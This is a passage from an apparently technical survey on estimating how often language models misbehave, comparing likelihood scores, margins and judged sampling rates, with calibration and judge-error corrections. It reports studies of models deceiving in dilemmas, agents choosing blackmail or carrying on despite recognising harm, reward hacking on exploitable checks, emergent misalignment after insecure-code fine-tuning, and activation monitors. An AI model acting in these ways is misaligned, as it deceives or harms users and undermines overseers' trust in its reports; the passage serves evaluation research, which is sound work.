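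For misbehaviour, the difference between the readings can be large and tends to go in one direction. Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, gave six open models dilemmas in which honesty has a downside, such as losing a raise by crediting a teammate's work. Without reasoning, the models gave the honest option the higher probability about 80% of the time. Reasoning made them more honest, and longer reasoning generally had a larger effect. The dilemmas that flipped from deception to honesty varied greatly between models, with an average overlap of only 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. So we can't use the effect of reasoning on one model to correct another model's scores.

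*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used a stricter control. Before choosing, a model either reasoned about what was at stake or plainly restated the situation, with the same limit of 512 tokens. On scenarios that had tempted each model, reasoning reduced the probability of the option that broke a moral norm by 0.350 for Llama 3.1 8B and by 0.077 for OLMo-3 7B, relative to the restatement, so the extra text alone can't explain the drops. Llama's probability after reasoning was about 30% of its level after the restatement, and OLMo's was about 72%, though OLMo rarely finished its reasoning within the limit.

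Reasoning can also make harmful choices more likely. Reblitz-Richardson also wrote scenarios in which following an approval rule lets someone else come to harm, and in these, reasoning made OLMo-3 and GPT-OSS-20B more likely to follow the rule. A likelihood score measured without reasoning can therefore be too high or too low, depending on the dilemma.

Reblitz-Richardson made the most direct check of a score taken with the reasoning switched off, using GPT-OSS-20B. The study closed the model's reasoning section while it was still empty, read the preferred letter, and compared it with the answer the model gave when sampled. The two matched only 68.8% of the time. When the sampled answers also came without reasoning, they matched 76.6% of the time, still below the 80% minimum the study had set in advance. So forcing the letter and removing the reasoning each account for some of the mismatch.

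Measuring the probability after one reasoning text isn't enough either. In the experiments by Yuan and colleagues, models consistently gave their final choice a probability above 0.9, given the one reasoning text that preceded it. But when the researchers sampled five reasoning texts for the same dilemma, a large share of the deceptive answers became honest, while honest answers seldom changed. The choice was also often hard to predict from the reasoning. Another model that read the reasoning predicted honest choices with about 97% accuracy, but did no better than chance on deceptive ones.

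Another difficulty is that an answer forced partway through the model's reasoning can differ from the one it would give after finishing. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, estimate how likely each final answer is by letting the model continue many times from the same point and counting the answers it reaches. This better measures what the model will do, but it again requires the compute to draw many samples.

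Some of the outcome may be settled before the model writes anything. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activations. Before any reasoning had been produced, the classifier could in some cases predict whether the model would call a tool. The method needs activations and training examples, so it doesn't justify relying on the answer-token score, but it does show that a measurement taken before any reasoning can still carry some information about the action.

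### Agents that reason

An agent reasons and acts many times in one task, so the sum has to cover whole histories:

P(harmful action) = Σ P(history) × P(harmful action next | history),

where a history contains everything up to that point, including the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and what the tools returned, and the sum covers every history from which the agent could take its first harmful action. Scoring a tool call at one chosen point gives the second factor for one history. If the evaluator wrote that history, the agent might never produce it.

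In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) took reasoning texts in which four models decided to blackmail someone, and resampled the rest of the text 100 times from each sentence to see how often blackmail still followed. They then tried inserting sentences meant to discourage it, such as an ethical doubt. Handwritten sentences had little effect, but sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself had generated at that point worked much better, and some eliminated the blackmail entirely. A score computed after reasoning that the evaluator wrote could therefore be misleading, because the model may respond to that reasoning differently than to its own.

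An agent's answer to a direct question about its situation is also a weak guide to what it will do. When Zhou and colleagues showed agents the relevant screens and asked whether to go ahead, the agents recognised the harm. But when the agents carried out the task, the general-purpose open-weight and flagship models caused the harm in 71% to 92% of runs without reasoning and in 18% to 52% with it. Even with reasoning, the agent often noticed the problem and carried on. In 81% to 87% of the harmful runs by one DeepSeek model, the conflict appeared in the reasoning before the agent confirmed the booking or order.

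## Likelihood scores in models fine-tuned to misbehave

Evaluators usually don't know whether a model has the tendency they are measuring, so when a likelihood score and a behaviour rate disagree, it is hard to tell which one is misleading. Models with emergent misalignment make a better test. Domingues and colleagues define emergent misalignment as an increase in misaligned behaviour caused by fine-tuning, where both the prompts and the misaligned content lie outside the training topic and the change doesn't come from a loss of ability. For example, a model trained on bad medical advice doesn't qualify just because it gives more bad medical advice. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the model then suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out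 humanity.

Researchers can sample from a model fine-tuned to misbehave until they are sure that it does, and they can use the original model as a control. They can also build a second control by fine-tuning the original on the same prompts with good answers. Domingues and colleagues did this for 12 of their 13 datasets and found almost no increase in misalignment, so the bad answers caused the misalignment, not fine-tuning itself. A good likelihood score should therefore rise much more after fine-tuning on bad answers than after fine-tuning on good ones.

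### One harmful answer in three models

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) compared three versions of the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the instruction-tuned model, and a misaligned model fine-tuned from the instruction-tuned one on insecure code. The prompt asked the model for one thing it wanted, and the supplied answer was a wish to kill humans who were dangerous to it. Giordani added up the answer's log-probabilities token by token. The totals were similar for the base and misaligned models, but the instruction-tuned model's total fell further below theirs as the answer became more unethical. After the words "I wish I could", the instruction-tuned model gave higher probability to continuations like "help" and "provide", while the other two spread their probability over a wider range of words, including "control" and "erase".

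Giordani infers that training on insecure code erodes the model's earlier safety training and lets the base model's tendencies return, rather than teaching the model new misbehaviour.

One example can show that the instruction-tuned model gives this particular answer a lower probability than the other two do. It can't show that the difference has anything to do with harm, because there is no acceptable answer to compare it with. Giordani's appendix has a broader test, with average log-probabilities for 400 examples from each of nine datasets. These are four of them:

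| Text scored | Base | Instruction-tuned | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to factual questions | −43.1 | −77.5 | −33.9 |
| Answers to everyday requests | −95.3 | −123.9 | −81.9 |
| Compliance with harmful requests | −171.2 | −235.3 | −164.7 |
| Veiled insults | −115.2 | −187.1 | −100.9 |

Of the three models, the instruction-tuned one gave the lowest probability to all nine datasets, including the harmless ones, and Giordani notes that the pattern was much the same for harmful and harmless text. This is probably because instruction tuning narrows a model's predictions. The instruction-tuned model's next-token probabilities were the most concentrated on every dataset, which leaves less probability for text it would have worded differently. The misaligned model gave higher probabilities than the base model to eight of the nine datasets, so it had not simply returned to the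 base model's probabilities.

Giordani also found that the misaligned model's activations drifted towards the base model's in the later layers, but this too happened on both harmful and harmless text. The theory of eroded safety training may still be right, but the probability of one harmful answer is weak evidence for it, because the probability of a correct answer about watermelon seeds would have changed in the same direction.

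### A margin as the main measure

A paired margin is the difference between the log-probabilities a model gives to a misaligned and an aligned answer to the same prompt. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) uses one as its main measure of misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The margin covers 195 pairs of answers to 75 prompts and sums log-probabilities over tokens instead of averaging them. To build each pair, Nadaf sampled 96 answers from three published misaligned models, had a judge score them, and picked a misaligned and an aligned answer of similar length. If the aligned answers had come from the original model, the margin would partly have measured differences in writing style.

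One of Nadaf's three reasons for preferring the margin to a judged rate is that the judge's scores were coarse. The judge could give any alignment score from 0 to 100, but across 2,100 answers it used only ten values, and more than four fifths of its scores were 20 or 30. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30, so the rate was close to the share of answers that the judge scored 20.

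Judged rates also failed to separate models that ought to differ. Nadaf fine-tuned some copies of the model on insecure code and others on the same code with a prompt that presented it as teaching material, a change that had largely removed emergent misalignment in Betley and colleagues' experiments. The original model never misbehaved in 400 sampled answers. The copies trained on insecure code misbehaved in 1.8% to 5.2% of answers, while those trained with the teaching prompt, which were expected to misbehave less, did so in 4.5% to 8.0%.

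The remaining reason is that the margin is differentiable, meaning one can calculate how a tiny change to any of the model's weights would affect it. Nadaf used this to calculate the effect of the first training step. The step on insecure code pushed the margin towards misaligned answers more than the step on educational code did for 69% of prompts, but the difference was only about 7% of the push common to both.

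Differentiability is a real advantage of likelihood scores, because a count of judged answers isn't differentiable. The coarseness of the judge's scores is easier to fix without giving up sampling. Domingues and colleagues average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives to each, which makes the score for each answer continuous. Sampling's failure to separate the models is harder to interpret, because a margin that does separate them may be more sensitive than sampling, or it may be measuring something other than misbehaviour.

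Nadaf's own results suggest that a good deal of it is something else. By the end of training, the margin had risen by an average of 39.5 on insecure code and 35.0 on the educational version. In another experiment, Nadaf trained one model on bad data from four subjects and another on harmless data of the same amount and variety:

| | Bad data | Harmless data |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in log-probability of misaligned answers | 128.2 | 115.2 |
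| Misaligned share of sampled answers | 26.9% | 1.0% |

Subtracting the log-probabilities of the aligned answers doesn't fix the comparison, since the increases in the two models' full margins differed by only 6.3. One model misbehaved 27 times as often as the other, but an evaluator with only these scores would have thought them fairly similar.

The paper's central finding is based on sampled answers. Nadaf had the original model read the same text attributed to either a reckless or a careful writer, and identified a small set of directions in its activations that distinguished the two. Blocking those directions throughout a harmful fine-tune cut the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the main direction to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. The blocked model also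 stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, so the intervention may have removed more than broad misalignment. Still, these effects are too large to depend on whether the judge scored an answer 20 or 30.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) relied on a judge's scores but called for a continuous, calibrated measure of alignment, and Nadaf offers the margin as one. The margin is continuous, but a rise of 39.5 doesn't convert into any particular rate of misbehaviour. Taken literally as a change in odds, the rise would be a factor of about 10¹⁷.

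### A margin of zero and a rate of 40%

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) measured margins and sampled behaviour on the same prompts. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on extreme-sports recommendations. They averaged the margin per token. To estimate the rate of misaligned answers, they sampled 16 answers to each of nine prompts at temperature 1, without truncation. They counted an answer as misaligned if a judge scored it below 30 for alignment and at least 70 for coherence.

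| Model | Misaligned answers | Mean margin | Prompts with a positive margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | −0.009 | 4 of 9 |
| Finance | 50.7% | 0.013 | 3 of 9 |
| Sports | 41.7% | −0.022 | 3 of 9 |

Margins this close to zero mean that the tokens of the two supplied answers are about equally probable on average. They don't show that the models have no particular tendency to misbehave, since a well-behaved model should have a clearly negative margin.

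Near-zero margins don't imply a rate near 50% either, because the rate depends on the total probability of all answers of each kind. In the example of the invented client, suppose a fine-tuned model blames the software in 40% of its answers and is honest in 60%. If there are 4 billion ways to blame the software and 6 billion ways to be honest, all equally probable within each kind, then every answer has the same probability and the margin between any two is zero. If there are instead only 6 million ways to be honest, each honest answer is a thousand times more probable and the margin (summed over tokens) drops to −6.9, although the model still blames the software 40% of the time.

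The shift from the original model is more informative. Say the original blamed the software in 0.04% of answers, using the same wordings:

| | 6 billion honest wordings | 6 million honest wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Margin in the original model | −7.4 | −14.3 |
| Margin in the fine-tuned model | 0 | −6.9 |
| Shift | 7.4 | 7.4 |

The number of wordings affects both models equally, so it cancels. This leaves the change in the log-odds of blaming the software, which is what an evaluator wants to measure.

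Real shifts are harder to interpret because fine-tuning also changes which wordings a model prefers. Haseeb and Tahir don't give the original model's margin on the nine prompts, but they report shifts for the other 60 prompts in their set. On 50 of these, the average shift was 0.448 for the medical model, 0.470 for finance and 0.412 for sports, and 149 of the 150 individual shifts were towards the misaligned answer. On the other ten prompts, the averages were 0.290, 0.296 and 0.290, and 27 of 30 shifts were in that direction. So the shifts correctly indicate that all three models became more misaligned, which the margins near zero didn't. But if the answers were 200 tokens long, a shift of 0.29 per token would total 58, far more than any plausible change in the rate of misaligned answers could produce. Most of it must come from changes in content and style within each kind of answer.

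A harmless fine-tune is therefore a useful second control. Haseeb and Tahir trained one on good medical advice, and its margin on the ten prompts was −0.151. They don't report how far this was from the original model's margin, so we can't tell how much of the 0.29 difference would also have come from harmless training. A judge found no misaligned answers in 112 samples from this model, though on a different set of prompts.

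The averages for the nine prompts also depend heavily on one prompt. All three models preferred its misaligned answer, by margins of 0.62, 0.61 and 0.50. Without it, the averages would be about −0.09, −0.06 and −0.09. Small differences between the averages mean little. Over 200 tokens, the gap between the finance and sports models would make the odds of the misaligned string, relative to the aligned one, about a thousand times higher in one model than in the other, but their sampled rates were 51% and 42%.

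Changes within a single model looked much better. Haseeb and Tahir found a few attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that seemed to carry the misalignment, and replaced the output of these heads with the original model's. They replaced five heads per model for the sampled answers, and the three heads shared by all the models for the margins.

| Model | Fall in misaligned answers | Fall in mean margin |
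|---|---|---|
| Medical | 16.0 points | 0.057 |
| Finance | 38.2 points | 0.120 |
| Sports | 30.6 points | 0.100 |

The two falls are nearly proportional, as we would expect if shifts in a margin tracked changes in behaviour. But three models and two slightly different interventions are too few to establish a rule.

### Who wrote the reference answers

The medical model wrote both answers in every pair, and Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that this may favour it. The margin removes a model's usual advantage on its own text only if that advantage is equal for misaligned and aligned answers. It is probably unequal, because harmful training should change a model's misaligned answers more than its aligned ones. The medical model's measured shift may therefore be too large.

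The other two models have the opposite problem. The finance model may misbehave in ways the medical model wouldn't, perhaps by recommending a reckless bet in answer to an unrelated question, and the margin doesn't count these. The finance model had the highest rate of misaligned answers on the nine prompts, yet it scored the supplied aligned answer higher on six of them. The bias can't be overwhelming, because the finance model also had the largest shift on the main set of prompts.

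Nadaf pools answers from three models, which reduces the dependence on any one of them, but a model trained on something new may still misbehave in a way that none of the three did. Choosing the pairs with the widest gap in judged alignment also favours extreme answers over typical ones.

### Whether margins move first during training

Developers could stop a training run early if a score rose before any misbehaviour appeared in samples. In principle, the log-probability of unwanted text can rise this early, because it shows changes in probability even when the text is too unlikely to appear in samples.

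There seems to be time for a warning before emergent misalignment appears. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested models every five steps as they learned to write insecure code, and found that on average 93% of the learning came before any emergent misalignment appeared in sampled answers. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study from OpenAI, also suggests that the narrow misbehaviour may appear slightly before the broad kind. Both relied on sampled behaviour, so they don't show how a likelihood margin would have changed during that period.

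Nadaf measured the margin at six points during training. These are the average rises at three of them:

| Training step | Insecure code | Educational control |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 37.4 | 34.5 |
| 100 | 38.7 | 34.8 |
| 375 | 39.5 | 35.0 |

About 95% of the rise on insecure code had happened by step 20. That is early, but without sampled rates from the same steps it doesn't show that the margin moved before the behaviour did. An alarm set to go off at a rise of 30 would also have gone off for the control. This might not count as a false alarm, because the controls ended up misbehaving in 4.5% to 8.0% of answers, but the alarm would very likely also have gone off for the model trained on harmless data from four subjects.

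Across prompts, the calculation for the first training step correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with how far the margin later moved. But the calculation for one dataset predicted the movement under training on the other nearly as well, so it mostly identifies prompts whose margins move easily under any training.

The research group EleutherAI tracked both log-probabilities and sampled behaviour for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored instead of doing the task. It fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on coding problems with exploitable checks and saved the model at intervals. It then tried to predict, from the first few saved versions, which types of exploit would eventually appear in more than 10% of answers. The trend in the log-probability of example exploits predicted this no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50 at the earliest cutoff and 0.45 at a slightly later one.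 An importance-sampling estimate, which started the model's reasoning with text likely to lead to an exploit and corrected for how improbable that text was, reached 0.90 and 1.00 at the same cutoffs.

EleutherAI points out that the prediction task was easy, because it mainly involved telling a model trained on exploits from models trained on other data. That makes the failure of the log-probabilities more striking. However, EleutherAI scored each exploit straight after the prompt, although the model normally reasons before it answers, and didn't subtract the log-probability of an honest solution. The difference between the two log-probabilities, measured after reasoning, might predict better. Sampling also found exploits even at the first checkpoint, where about 10,000 attempts produced two.

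The best results for early warning come from measuring a model's activations instead of its likelihood scores. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked the activations of four models along seven directions, such as honesty and power-seeking, and sampled answers every ten steps to measure misalignment. Their monitor raised the alarm by the time the misaligned share passed 6% in 20 of 24 dangerous runs, though some of those alarms may have come at that point rather than before it. It wrongly flagged only 2.0% of safe checkpoints. But they had fitted the monitor to sampled misalignment rates from earlier training runs, including harmless ones, so its alarm level could allow for harmless drift. A margin could be calibrated the same way, by setting the alarm level on some training runs and testing it on others.

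## When a likelihood score is calibrated to behaviour

An alarm needs only a threshold, but an evaluator who wants to report how often a model misbehaves has to convert the score into a rate. Researchers call probabilities calibrated when they match frequencies, but they use the word for three comparisons: a string's probability with how often the model produces it, a likelihood score with how often the model misbehaves, and a model's probabilities with how often things are true in the world.

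### Three kinds of calibration

A string's probability matches its sampling frequency by construction. If a model gives "Blame the software" a probability of 0.02 under the decoding settings in use, 2% of its samples will start with that string, apart from numerical noise. Comparing the two therefore mainly checks the evaluator's code. In 10,000 samples, the string should appear about 200 times, and a count below 172 or above 228 would happen by chance only about one time in 20. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) mentions two errors this check could catch: reading the probabilities at the wrong position in the text, and failing to notice that the model is about to ignore the required format.

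*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) used multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey to compare the first-token probabilities of the answer letters with the share of repeated samples that chose each option. The average similarity ranged from 0.960 to 0.992 depending on the model, where 1 means identical distributions. Agreement was far worse in the survey experiments by Wang and colleagues, where the models wrote free answers.

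Only experiments can show whether a score predicts the behaviour rate, and a result for one model and one kind of prompt may not hold for another.

Most papers on calibration concern facts about the world. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, group a model's sampled answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. They call the model calibrated if, for example, answers that make up 70% of its samples for a question are right 70% of the time. In more than 650 experiments, base models that answered without reasoning were nearly always well calibrated, while instruction-tuned models were often overconfident. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average but calibration error by 13.1%. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) study text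 instead of facts in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, asking whether a model's uncertainty about its own text matches how badly it predicts human text.

A model's probabilities don't need to match real-world frequencies to measure its propensities. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, give the example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The best single guess is always heads, so a model trained to answer correctly should give "heads" a probability near 1. That is an excellent estimate of what the model will answer, even though it is a poor estimate of how the coin behaves. Similarly, a model that gives a deceptive answer a probability of 1% will produce it in 1% of samples, however often people in that situation deceive.

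### Fitting a map from score to rate

To calibrate a score to behaviour, an evaluator scores a set of prompts, samples many outputs for each under the deployed settings, and has a judge label the outputs. The evaluator then fits a curve from score to behaviour rate on some of the prompts and tests it on the others. The test needs separate prompts because more samples from the same ones would only show how well the curve fits the prompts it was fitted to.

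Here is an invented data set. Eight prompts describe the client dilemma in different ways. The score is the probability of the letter for blaming the software in a forced choice, and the model also writes 1,000 free answers to each prompt. On the four prompts used for fitting, the scores are 2%, 5%, 10% and 30%, and the judge flags 3, 4, 11 and 29 answers. Taken literally, the scores predict 470 bad answers in total, but there are 47, so the simplest map divides the score by ten. These are the four held-out prompts:

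| Score | Bad answers in 1,000 | Observed rate | Rate predicted by the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2 | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 8% | 9 | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 18 | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| 40% | 43 | 4.3% | 4.0% |

The score puts the prompts in exactly the right order and overstates every rate about tenfold. A rank correlation would be a perfect 1 and would never reveal the problem. Log loss does reveal it:

log loss = −average of [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

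where p is the predicted rate for the prompt and y is 1 for a bad answer and 0 for a good one. On the held-out prompts the raw score has a log loss of 0.230. Ignoring the score and predicting the average rate from the fitting prompts (1.2%) for everything gives 0.092, and the map gives 0.083. So the raw score does much worse than no score at all, until someone divides it by ten.

A reliability curve plots the same comparison, with the predicted rate on one axis and the observed rate on the other. Calibrated predictions fall on the diagonal. For rare behaviour both axes should be logarithmic, or most of the points will crowd into one corner. The low end also needs error bars, because two bad answers in 1,000 are compatible with any rate from about 0.02% to 0.7%. The first row of the table is therefore a weak test of the map.

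Real scores can have the same fault. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* compares methods of changing what a model believes, using both log-probabilities and judged samples. In a test with fictional entities on Llama 3.3 70B, one method beat another by 33.8 percentage points when measured by log-probabilities, but by only 15.8 points when measured by samples.

Calibration also depends on how common the behaviour is in the sample used for fitting. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* reports an AUROC of 0.764 for the phrase "I can't" on a balanced sample, although the model refused only 32% of the 11,000 prompts. AUROC doesn't depend on that proportion, but a map fitted to equal numbers of refusals and compliant answers would overestimate the odds of refusal on the original prompts roughly twofold. For a behaviour that occurs in 1% of answers, fitting to a balanced sample would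 overestimate the odds 99-fold.

### Maps for very rare behaviour

Dividing by ten works in the invented example because the error is the same at every level. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used a more flexible map:

rate = a × (estimate)^c + b.

The factor a corrects a constant over- or underestimate, the exponent c stretches or compresses the logarithmic scale, and b sets a floor, so that an estimate of zero doesn't become a rate of zero. The researchers were estimating how often random inputs would make a small model choose a particular token under greedy decoding. They selected 256 tokens with true rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000, measured from about four billion samples. To test the curve, they left out one token at a time, fitted it to the rest and predicted the rate of the token left out.

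Ordinary measures of error barely register mistakes at these rates. If the true rate is one in a million and the estimate is one in 100,000, the mistake adds less than 0.00001 to the log loss. Wu and Hilton instead used the Itakura–Saito loss,

loss = p/q − log(p/q) − 1,

where p is the true rate and q the estimate. It depends only on the ratio, so a tenfold error counts equally at one in 100 and one in a billion. It also penalises underestimates more heavily, with a loss of 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate and 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate.

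Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that fitting this map requires the true rates, and someone who had those would not need the estimates. They propose a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero and lets the evaluator choose how much more to penalise underestimates than overestimates. That choice can change which estimation method scores best. With roughly equal penalties, their own method often beat the strongest earlier one they tested, but the earlier one could win when underestimates were penalised much more heavily, because it tended to overestimate.

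Their objection applies to any map that an evaluator fits on prompts where bad answers are common enough to count and then uses on prompts where they are too rare to count. In the invented data, dividing by ten turns a score of one in a million into a rate of one in ten million, but no prompt in the data has a rate anywhere near that low. The line that Jaipersaud and Creager fitted from choices to actions would turn the same score into a rate of 3.4%. The same problem affects forecasts for prompts that nobody has sampled, and those forecasts need their own test.

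One can also train a model to predict how often it will give each answer. Nakkiran and colleagues added a small set of trainable weights to base versions of Qwen2.5 and trained those weights to output, from the question alone, how the model's sampled answers would be distributed. This training needs only samples, not correct answers. They found that the models that learned to do this well were also the ones whose confidence matched their accuracy. When base models reasoned step by step on maths problems, their confidence no longer matched their accuracy. If a model can't predict its answer before reasoning, a score read before reasoning probably can't be mapped to a precise rate either.

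### How post-training sharpens the distribution

A map fitted to one model may fail on another because post-training, the training that turns a base model into a product, changes how spread out the probabilities are as well as what the model does. Much of it is reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, often with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, give the distribution that such training would reach if it succeeded completely:

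P_new(y | x) = P_old(y | x) × exp(R(y, x) / β) ÷ Z(x),

where R is the reward for answer y, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Z(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in a paired margin, which changes by

(R for the unwanted answer − R for the acceptable answer) ÷ β.

Suppose every unwanted answer earns a reward of 0 and every acceptable one earns 1. The margin then falls by 10 when β is 0.1 and by 20 when β is 0.05. The log-odds of the behaviour fall by exactly the same amount, so the shift in the margin is perfectly calibrated. But rewards usually also reflect tone, length and formatting. If the acceptable reference answer earns another 0.3 for its tone and β is 0.05, the margin falls by a further 6, a factor of about 400 in the odds, though the model needn't have become any more honest. Developers rarely publish the rewards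 or β, so outsiders can't correct for this.

The amount of sharpening can even differ between prompts. Some training counts a group of k attempts as a success if any one of them succeeds. Matrenok and colleagues show that this is equivalent to replacing β with

β ÷ [k × (1 − p)^(k−1)],

where p is the trained model's success rate on the prompt. With β at 0.5 and k at 4, training multiplies the odds of success by about 1.07 on a prompt where p ends up at 80%, and by about 340 where it ends up at 10%.

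Sharpening is easy to see in the first token of an answer. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* measured these average probabilities on school maths problems:

| Model | Most probable first token | Twentieth most probable |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.739 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.653 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | 0.773 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 0.974 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
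| Gemma 4 31B, instruction-tuned | 0.995 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ |

The base version of Gemma 4 had a much flatter distribution. The comparison doesn't identify which stage of post-training caused the change, but the study also found that the top token's probability rose steadily during reinforcement learning. The Llama model and the larger Qwen2.5 model give their top tokens similar probabilities, yet the twentieth most likely token is more than 2,000 times less probable in the Qwen model. An evaluator who scored an unwanted opening at that rank would conclude that the Qwen model was far safer, even though the models might differ only in how concentrated their probability is on their usual first words.

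*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measured how widely models spread probability over whole answers, using a branching factor, the effective number of tokens a model chooses between at each step. Post-training reduced it by a factor of two to five overall, and from about 12 to 1.2 at the start of some answers. Suppose two models each blame the software in 1% of their answers, always in 20 tokens, with branching factors of 3 and 1.2 for those answers. A typical wording then has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹² in the first model and 3 × 10⁻⁴ in the second. If the evaluator happens to supply one of the second model's own wordings, that model looks about 90 million times worse than the first, even though both blame the software equally often. With any other wording, it may look much better.

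Log-probabilities from different models are not on a common scale. The safest approach is to fit a separate map from log-probability to behaviour rate for each model and compare the predicted rates. If that takes too much work, comparing two versions of one model, with a harmless fine-tune as a control, can at least show whether the propensity rose or fell.

### When the judge is wrong more often than the model

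A map can't be more accurate than the behaviour rates used to fit it, and for rare behaviour those rates may consist mostly of the judge's mistakes. Let θ be the true rate, r the share of bad answers that the judge catches, and f the share of good answers that it wrongly flags. Then

measured rate = r × θ + f × (1 − θ).

If one answer in 10,000 is bad, a judge that catches every bad answer but wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000 would flag about 11 answers in 10,000 samples, of which one would be bad. The measured rate would be about 0.11%, eleven times the true rate.

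Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, apply this formula to Pinterest posts, using a language model to label those that break the rules. Missing a tenth of the violations lowers the measured rate by only a tenth, however rare violations are, but the relative error from false alarms grows without limit as the true rate falls. Dobi and colleagues correct for false alarms once f reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. By that standard, an evaluator studying a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 answers can ignore false alarms only if the judge makes fewer than about one per 100,000 answers. False alarms also distort a score-to-rate map, because a constant false-alarm rate looks just like the floor b.

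The standard correction, published by Rogan and Gladen in 1978, solves the formula for the true rate:

θ = (measured rate − f) ÷ (r − f).

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when r − f is small, meaning that the judge flags bad answers hardly more often than good ones. At low rates it can be uninformative even with an excellent judge, because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers, both of which are uncertain. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include all the uncertainty in one variance:

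variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² r(1 − r)/m₁] ÷ (r − f)²,

where p is the measured rate in n samples, and people have checked the judge on m₀ good and m₁ bad answers. Suppose the judge flags 10 answers in 10,000. The 95% interval depends heavily on what the evaluator knows about the judge:

| What the evaluator knows | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The judge never errs | 0.10% | 0.048% to 0.184% |
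| f is exactly 0.1% and r is 100% | 0 | 0 to 0.084% |
| 1 false alarm in 1,000 good answers; 90 of 100 bad ones caught | 0 | 0 to 0.23% |
| 100 false alarms in 100,000 good answers; 90 of 100 bad ones caught | 0 | 0 to 0.10% |
| A person reads the 10 flagged answers and finds 1 bad; r is 100% | 0.01% | 0.0003% to 0.056% |

The third and fourth rows use Lee and colleagues' method with their small-sample adjustments, and are only approximate with so few errors. In the third row, about 94% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the false-alarm rate, so drawing more samples from the model would hardly help. Reading the ten flagged answers takes a few minutes and gives a tighter upper limit than checking the judge on 100,000 good answers. All five intervals assume independent samples. If the 10,000 answers came from 100 prompts and all ten flags from one of them, the average rate over similar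 prompts would be much less certain.

For a pass-or-fail test, *Noisy but Valid* (2026) accounts for the judge's errors by adjusting the limit instead of the estimate. The new limit is f + (r − f) × the old one, where f is the share of harmless answers the judge wrongly flags and r is the share of bad answers it catches. If f is 0.1% and r is 90%, a limit of 0.01% becomes 0.109%. The judge would flag 0.100% of answers from a model that never misbehaves, so the test has to distinguish 0.100% from 0.109%. At 95% confidence, the test needs roughly 360,000 samples to give that model even a 50% chance of passing. With a perfect judge, 30,000 samples with no misbehaviour would be enough to pass.

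*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that researchers can measure a judge's errors once and reuse them to compare several models only if the judge makes the same errors on every model. A fine-tuned model that writes in an odd style could easily break this assumption. A rise in f from 0.1% to 0.2% would then look like a new behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 answers.

Reading the flagged answers removes false alarms but doesn't reveal the bad answers that the judge missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied judges that monitor AI agents handling transactions and estimated that they recognised only about a fifth of the known kinds of fault. In one data set the judge flagged nothing, so the Rogan–Gladen correction had no flags to adjust. If a judge caught a random fifth of bad answers, zero flags in 10,000 would still limit the true rate to about 0.15%, five times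 the limit from the rule of three. If the judge can't detect some kinds of fault, zero flags put no limit on how often those occur, and people have to read a sample of the answers that it passed.

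## Estimating how often a model misbehaves when sampling almost never shows it

To fit a map from scores to rates, an evaluator needs prompts on which the model misbehaves often enough for the cases to be counted, but on many prompts it misbehaves too rarely. Several recent methods combine sampling with likelihoods to estimate the elicitation probability of a single prompt, summed over all wordings of the misbehaviour. Most of them make the misbehaviour more common and then correct the estimate for that increase.

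### Importance sampling

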